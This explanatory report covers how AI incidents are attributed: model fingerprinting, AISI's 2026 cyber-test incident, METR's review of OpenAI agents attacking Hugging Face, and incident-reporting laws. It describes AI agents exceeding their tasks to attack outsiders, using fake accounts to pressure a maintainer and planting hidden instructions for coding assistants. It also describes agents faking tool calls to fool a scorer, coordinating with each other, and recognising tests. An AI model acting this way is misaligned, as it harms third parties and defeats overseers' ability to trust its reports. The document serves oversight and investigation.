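There is a good argument for keeping these methods secret. Just Security quotes the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who warned that countries which learn how an agency caught them can hide their tracks better next time. Once Comey had revealed that the hackers sometimes forgot to use their proxies, they had good reason to be more careful. Disclosure can also make allies less willing to share intelligence. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD and its military counterpart became much more cautious about sharing it after American officials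 told the press about a "western ally" with access to Russian hackers.

Agencies can test a finding without publishing the evidence. Comey had a team from across the intelligence community look for other explanations of the Sony attack, and it also concluded that North Korea was responsible. A check like this can catch an analyst's mistake, but it does less to reassure someone who suspects that the whole government has a motive to blame North Korea.

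That suspicion could be harder to dispel after an AI incident. If an agency announced that foreign hackers had manipulated a model, the finding would help the developer, which could say it was a victim. The developer's transcripts might show whether the model would have acted the same way without the hackers. If the agency kept its intercepts secret and the developer its transcripts, outsiders would have to trust both.

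Prosecutors sometimes make more of the evidence public. Keitner counts, in *Attribution by Indictment*, more than a dozen US indictments since 2014 that implicate China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in malicious cyber activity, ten of them from 2018. An indictment sets out specific allegations that other investigators can compare with what they know, although a court tests the evidence only if the case comes to trial. An indictment also needs a defendant, and prosecutors can't charge a model. If no person ordered an attack, they would have to decide whether the developer or its staff had committed a crime.

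## What government AI institutes learn from testing models

Intelligence agencies may be able to find the person who ordered an attack, but they learn much less about a model that acted without orders. Government AI institutes have roughly the opposite strengths. They test models, often before public release, and keep records of what the models did. After an incident, investigators can use these records to judge whether a model was capable of the act and whether the traces resemble its usual behaviour. If an institute can still run the model, it can also recreate the situation and see what the model does.

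An institute can sometimes see things that a paying customer can't. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability, it runs models without the developers' safety filters, so its records show what a model attempts when those filters aren't blocking it. Its staff can also sometimes read a model's full chain of thought, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did for Anthropic and OpenAI models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

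### What each institute can obtain

AISI depends on developers' consent. In September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and it has since announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. In July 2024 the British government promised legislation on the most powerful models, which might have made some cooperation compulsory, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

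The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also got access to models through agreements with developers. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers to demand information and access to models.

Institutes can test a model whose weights are public without anyone's consent. For closed models, a developer that cooperates voluntarily can presumably decide which versions to share and when. Pre-release tests cover models that developers plan to release, so an institute may never get to test an internal-only model like the OpenAI research model that did most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

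Testing doesn't give an institute customers' logs. If a criminal used Claude in an attack, AISI's test transcripts could show how Claude tends to carry out attacks, but Anthropic, a cloud company or the criminal would hold the criminal's prompts.

An institute may also know more than it publishes. In December 2026, AISI reported results for a model it calls DERWENT without disclosing who made it, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

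### Was the model capable of it?

Capability tests are better at ruling out models than at identifying the one responsible. If a model keeps failing at steps much easier than those the attacker completed, investigators have some reason to look elsewhere. If it succeeds, it is one of a growing number of models that could have carried out the attack. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that AISI had built. Once several models can pass the hardest test, passing it does little to identify which one was responsible.

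These tests could still have helped Hugging Face, which couldn't tell whether its attacker was using a commercial model or an open-weight one. In the same month, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An investigator could have asked whether those older closed models could carry out the hardest steps of the intrusion. If they couldn't, that would have suggested the attacker was using a newer commercial model, but not which company made it.

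It is hard to establish through testing that a model could not have carried out an attack. AISI has found that models do better when testers let them use more computing power, so a model that failed a test might succeed for an attacker who gives it more. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion and shared notes, so a test of a single agent would probably underestimate what such a group could do.

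Success on an evaluation can also mislead, because a model that cheats may get the answer without having the skill under test. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For an investigator of the Hugging Face intrusion, though, evidence of cheating might have been more useful than the scores, since the agents broke in to steal the answers to a test.

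### Matching a model's habits to the traces

Models given the same job tend to do it in slightly different ways. Researchers can use these differences as evidence of which model was involved in an incident, a method called fingerprinting. They record known models doing similar tasks, train a classifier to recognise each model from measurable features such as wording or the pauses between actions, and then run it on the traces from the incident. This can work well when the conditions match those of the training data.

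Identifying a model is easiest when the investigator can question it. LLMmap, a method published in 2025, sends a few chosen queries to an application and identifies the model from its replies, with more than 95% accuracy across 42 model versions. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) disguises its questions as the checks that websites use to keep out bots. Asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue. Ten questions of this kind were enough to identify the right model among 25 with 99% accuracy. But a victim can use this approach only while the agent is still visiting and answering questions.

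Most investigators will have only the traces of what a model did. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to identify 14 models from their clicks, scrolls and timing as they browsed Wikipedia and Amazon. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 96% for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks and 45% for the least recognisable on another. Random guessing would score about 7%.

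Those results are for models running in the same harness, another word for scaffolding. When the researchers trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, its performance fell almost to chance. Training it on both brought the average F1 back to between 74% and 81%. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) also warns that investigators can mistake the effects of a harness for those of a model. But *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses and finds stable patterns attributable to the model after controlling for the task and the harness. So models do seem to behave in identifiable ways, but investigators need examples from enough harnesses to identify them.

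The experiments closest to a real intrusion use honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up to attract attackers. An earlier method called Trace used the commands agents ran to identify the right model family in 98% of sessions, but it had to distinguish only seven models in a single scenario. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with 15 models and with harnesses or kinds of task that were new to the classifier. Its honeypot offers passwords and keys, but the agent must first name its model and write some text, such as an explanation of a change it wants to make. The researchers identified the right model about 90% of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the names became useless, but the agents' writing still helped identify the models.

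They also identified which of four harnesses an agent was using, with 92% accuracy. For example, some harnesses mask passwords before the model sees them. If an agent later tries to log in with a masked password, the defender learns that its harness masks them.

The answer of a classifier that is 90% accurate can be strong evidence. Suppose the classifier chooses among 15 candidates, its mistakes are spread evenly, and it names model A. It would name A 90% of the time if A was responsible, but only about 0.7% of the time if a particular one of the other 14 was. The likelihood ratio between A and any one rival would be about 126. Mistakes are unlikely to be spread that evenly, because closely related models probably behave alike. If the classifier names A 10% of the time when a closely related model is responsible, the ratio between those two is only 9.

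Both calculations assume that the real culprit is among the 15. If there is a 50% chance of that, a 90% accurate classifier that always picks a candidate will be right 45% of the time. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether their classifier could detect models that were not in its training data. It usually did better than chance, but only slightly better for many models. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model for it to identify, was one of the hardest to detect as unfamiliar when left out of the training data.

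This would have been a serious problem in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face had recovered enough of the agents' actions for a classifier to work with, but outsiders had no examples from OpenAI's unreleased model to compare them with. A classifier might have picked GPT-5.6 Sol as the nearest match, identifying the right company but the wrong model for most of the attack. An institute that had tested the unreleased model could have made a better match. Institutes also have an advantage with released models, because they can record how a model attacks when its filters aren't stopping it.

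*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) cautions against relying on behavioural profiles for attribution because they are rough summaries of a whole system. Some operators also have a reason to disguise which model they use. The experiments in *AgentTrace* (2026) include open-weight models presented as OpenAI's GPT-4o, a swap a company might make to charge customers for an expensive model while serving a cheap one.

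Even a correct match leaves the operator unidentified, and models may make operators harder to recognise. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five state hacking groups, including Cozy Bear. In the ten experiments where it took over the simulated network, between 55% and 80% of the techniques it used appeared in the official profile of the group it was imitating. The researchers, several of whom work for a security company, conclude that this undermines attribution by technique. Their conclusion may be too strong. They scored the model against the same profiles its instructions came from, and hacking groups share many techniques, so a 55% match might not fool a careful analyst.

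In eight of those ten experiments, the model also turned the defenders' own security software into a channel for controlling the attack, a technique that none of the five profiles describes. An investigator who missed the human impostor might still recognise the model by behaviour like this.

### AISI's own incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test machines through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines.

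AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 attempts by seven models to solve two cyber ranges. In ten of these attempts, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. The table combines AISI's figures with the number of Mythos 5 runs given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
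|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the open-source project as a way to reach its target. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake accounts to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent files and messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for their AI coding assistants. In another case, an agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

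The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. A member of the public who received suspicious code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had the transcripts because it was running the models on its own machines. It therefore knew almost immediately which machine and model had acted and who was operating them. OpenAI and Hugging Face took a week to answer those questions. People on the receiving end could see little more than accounts with invented names, and because the agent used Tor, GitHub's connection records might not have led back to AISI.

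This time Anthropic needed evidence held by another organisation. Anthropic and AISI agreed that a few researchers from each could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted copies.

The agents hadn't escaped, since AISI had given them internet access to download tools. It had never told them not to use that access against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the agent think it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But the agent also went beyond its task in other runs where it had the instructions it needed. In its technical report, which Willison quotes, AISI said it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people.

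### Repeating the situation with one condition changed

Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier part of the transcript with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers added facts to this summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated realistic results for the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

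The researchers ran the experiment 25 times with no added facts, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16. They also gave Mythos 5 the same versions of the summary and asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed. After about four added facts, the model usually answered correctly. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

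These results make it hard to explain the attack as a mistake about who was real. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file containing instructions for Claude, though a human programmer who uses Claude would be expected to have such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake, although Anthropic had released the model that June. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning"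 and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they had too little information about its training to establish that.

The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. The researchers replaced these with neutral words in the reruns, so their results show that Mythos 5 would attack without the misleading words, but not how much those words contributed in July.

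Results from one incident may not carry over to another, even with the same model. When Anthropic reran its own Mythos 5 incident, a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading its malicious package by the original route. In AISI's reruns, similar statements didn't stop the model. To explain a particular act, an institute needs to recreate it, and for an incident elsewhere it would need the transcript from whoever was running the model.

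### Testing GPT-6 Astra after the incident

AISI also used what it had learned to test models that weren't involved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (28 September 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with something the target relies on, such as shared software. AISI gave the model simulated hacking challenges with its cyber filters off and found that it attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

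Järviniemi and colleagues later published results for eight models in 100 such scenarios. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge, because a similar summary had played a part in July. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
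| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the run was due to end. The zero for GPT-5.5 isn't entirely reassuring either. It held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A more capable model that reasoned as GPT-5.5 did might well attack.

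An investigator who used the table as evidence about a future incident could be misled, because the models differed greatly in how often they suspected that they were in a test. Taken at face value, the table makes this kind of attack 200 times as likely from Mythos 5 as from Mythos 5.1.

### When a model recognises the test

A model's beliefs about its situation can distort test results in opposite directions. It may attack more freely if it thinks its environment is simulated, because it expects no real harm, but it may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing whether it behaves well.

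GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which they were, so the 32% in the table may overstate what it would do on the real internet. AISI still counts the attacks as misbehaviour because they went beyond the model's instructions. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model does as its operators intend, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

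Models' ability to recognize tests is a growing problem for investigators. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure counts how often the model raised the possibility, not how often it was certain or behaved differently. But an investigator who reruns an incident with this model and sees it behave well will have trouble ruling out that it did so because it suspected a test.

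Making the simulation more realistic may help, but agents are good at investigating their surroundings. In April, AISI described an experiment in which an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes discovered that it was running at AISI, worked out who one of its operators was, and pieced together when the institute had done some of its research, even though AISI had tried to prevent this.

Models also make the opposite error and mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use, which is another reason to give little weight to a model's statement that nothing was real.

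The chain of thought that AISI relied on may also become less informative. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI's December report found that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear way to verify the models' written reasoning, but say they couldn't have understood the July incident without that reasoning.

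### Investigating its own mistakes

AISI was investigating an incident it had partly caused. It chose to allow internet access, ran the models without filters and made the mistake in the prompt. Its security team caught the Tor traffic through general monitoring, since nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI has acknowledged all of this and admitted that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It also began checking old test transcripts for similar behaviour. The check covers close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

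Still, an institute in this position has some incentive to emphasise what the model did wrong, and AISI's most detailed study does focus on the model. The main experiments varied what Mythos 5 knew about the maintainer. They didn't test how often it would have attacked if AISI had written the prompt correctly, or had told it at the start to leave outsiders alone. Both variations would be worth testing, because Anthropic found in its own incidents that giving a model an acceptable way to abandon an impossible task made a large difference. AISI (2026) does say that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves, which leaves much of the responsibility with the tester.

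Anthropic has the opposite incentive, to emphasise the set-up. It published its own analysis on 23 October, the same day as AISI's study. Both had access to the full transcripts, so each could notice if the other left out something important. However, they had discussed their findings with each other, and AISI depends on Anthropic's goodwill for future access, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigators would be.

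AISI said in August that it planned an independent review by METR, and by the time it published its study it was sharing the transcripts with METR for the review. It had also paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of evaluations.

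## How outsiders get developers' records, by invitation and by legal order

METR could review AISI's transcripts because AISI chose to share them. Most investigators from outside the developer have also got their evidence through voluntary sharing. The alternative is a legal order, such as a subpoena. A developer can fight an order in court, but it can't simply decline or choose the questions.

### The terms OpenAI set

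OpenAI and METR agreed terms on 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI named its models as the ones that had attacked Hugging Face. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and contracted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to join them. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Nearly all the transcripts it supplied were from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore couldn't examine the message boards that agents had been using during training since May, or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

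The two sides also agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself, ExploitGym, contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three items from a list METR had published earlier of what such an investigation should cover: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. So METR could say a lot about which models acted and how they reasoned, but very little about who was responsible.

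The investigators couldn't run the internal-only research model, which accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant nobody could rerun the incident with one condition changed, as Anthropic and AISI did with Mythos 5. Encryption doesn't destroy the model's weights, so OpenAI could presumably make it available to an investigator later.

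METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. It could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI redacted some context about how the research model was trained and used that might have helped readers judge why the model behaved as it did.

### How the evidence grew

The investigators had to ask for data, and OpenAI decided what to provide. The table shows how this changed between visits.

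| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Clearer on how agents reasoned about ethics; unsure how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Could trace who wrote and read messages, and found falsified tool calls |

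OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems, but this search missed most of the relevant agents. During the second visit, METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and identified 15 that concerned the attack. It could find the agent that wrote the message in only three cases. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six.

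Six out of 15 is 40%, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly have been about 16% to 68%. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for messages it had failed to trace, it estimated that METR's transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

METR had already asked for broader data on 3 August, but offered to go ahead without it if the report could explain what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying that assembling everything would take substantial extra time. On 12 August it changed its mind, shared the results of its own check and invited the investigators back. For the third visit, it ran a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

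The larger set of records changed the findings considerably. The investigators learned on the third visit that agents had successfully faked some of the tool calls in their own transcripts. They could also trace messages between agents and reconstruct projects involving hundreds of them. Without that visit, METR would have published a much less detailed report with a warning about missing data. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR, which could not have required it to give access.

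The finished report also revised the account of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers the wrong way, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked.

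METR's AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They classed 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting a solution or other agents' records. When the analysts had to pick one main motive for each agent, they put about 60% in the first group and 30% in the second. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Still, Hugging Face could not have made this distinction from the names of the files the agents took.

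OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the account left out the specific prompt the agents had received. According to METR, the instructions told agents to use only one intended vulnerability in the target. OpenAI hasn't published the wording, so readers have to rely on METR's description.

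### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, paid for the computing and had the right to redact the result. It can also decide whom to invite next time. In accounting, work done for a company on these terms would be hard to call an independent audit.

METR acknowledges in its report that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. In a footnote, the investigators write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They still stand by their substantive claims, and say OpenAI was forthcoming and generous with extra data.

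Their reply is fairly persuasive on the facts. The report describes about 700 agents attacking another company, says they very rarely held back for ethical reasons, and finds no case in which one tried to alert a human. A company that wanted to hide the incident would have cut those passages, but they mostly concern how the models behaved. The agreement did not cover the more awkward questions for OpenAI's managers, such as why staff let the tests continue after the warnings in June.

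METR's assurance that the redactions removed nothing important also has a limit. It doesn't cover sentences that the investigators softened before OpenAI asked.

The investigators argue that early access is valuable even on restrictive terms, and the evidence supports them. If they had waited for a government body with legal powers, they might have found fewer records, and staff might have remembered less. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that many people in AI safety have called for giving evaluators broader access so they can investigate more thoroughly.

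### METR's arrangements with Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, first said that the company was planning a METR review of its own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that preparing for the review led staff to find the January break-in before METR had reported anything. A company that knows an outsider will examine its files may search them more carefully.

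On 15 October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

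Six METR employees have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

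This improves on METR's earlier terms. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had carried out under the old terms. The reviewers explain that they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and that the company could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

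The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only such authority as the company could withdraw at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

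Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, which address some of his complaint about authority but not the main part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, and METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges is less convincing when he suggests the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, because companies that want to avoid scrutiny don't usually give outsiders staff-level access.

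AISI held the transcripts of its own July incident, which put it in the developer's position. METR was still reviewing them on 23 October.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigators relied on OpenAI's staff as well as its data. They spoke in some depth to nine of the company's researchers, partly to understand how the datasets were put together. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

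At the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the company's inquiry into the intrusion. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, and OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave for firing her was that she had looked at an executive's email.

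In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details from the material he shared. Wang had been given access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny being the source of a press report about OpenAI's Astra model.

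OpenAI denies that it was punishing the researchers it dismissed. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping outside evaluators inside OpenAI.

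Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI hasn't said which messages or documents it objected to. It also hasn't made clear how far METR was involved. Forlini writes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. But the company told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which seems to mean this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

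Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may act in good faith under unfinished rules, and a company may honestly believe that he shared too much. OpenAI also has a real interest in protecting its methods. But employees who saw METR's main contact lose his job may now ask a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question. Korbak and his colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify reducing METR's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and the company says it will keep that promise.

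### What the reporting laws require

Under a reporting law, a government receives some information without needing the developer's invitation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a frontier developer to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

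An incident report under SB 53 needs only the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require developers to include transcripts in the report or to keep them, and it exempts the reports from the state's public-records law. A developer that redacts its published safety documents must keep the unredacted versions for five years. An investigator would learn from them what the developer had planned to do, but little about what a model did on a particular day.

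SB 53 also protects safety staff who report certain serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. The law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells an evaluator more than the company allows can't count on its protection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more useful for attribution than the final law, because it required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

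The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. Under a code of practice for meeting these duties, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a report should eventually include a root cause analysis, with the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that helped produce them. Signatories promise to keep the relevant documents for at least five years.

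The Act also lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents and evaluate models. It can appoint independent experts and require access to a model and its source code, through an interface or other technical means. This access could allow the kind of reruns that METR couldn't do on OpenAI's research model. On 2 August 2026, three weeks after the intrusion ended, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

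EU law has separate rules on keeping automatic logs, but they apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. They don't require a developer to keep transcripts of its own hacking tests.

### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

Three of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident require harm. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, and nobody suggests that this happened. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The third is loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they didn't hurt anyone.

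That leaves the fourth definition, in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to bring it out, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's agents came fairly close. They faked tool calls in their transcripts and reasoned about evading OpenAI's automated security checks. ExploitGym is designed to test hacking, not whether a model will deceive its developer, so the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. However, METR found that the agents tampered with their transcripts to fool the test's scorer, and saw only rare and weak signs that they wanted to fool people. The cases of successful tampering it found were small experiments. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that none of this made a catastrophe materially more likely, and California's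 attorney general could answer that hundreds of agents had just broken into another company together.

The strongest evidence for reporting the incident therefore came from METR's third visit, in mid-August. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the 15 days ended on 4 August, when METR had only 285 transcripts and hadn't yet learned about the successful fakes. A developer can easily miss a reportable incident if the definition depends on details that take weeks to find.

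New York's amended law uses much the same definitions, so the answer there would be similar. It would have been much clearer under the June 2025 bill, which didn't require a death. That bill covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, provided the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face would have to argue that stolen code and compromised servers count as serious harm to property. The code of practice is more helpful because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and sets a five-day deadline.

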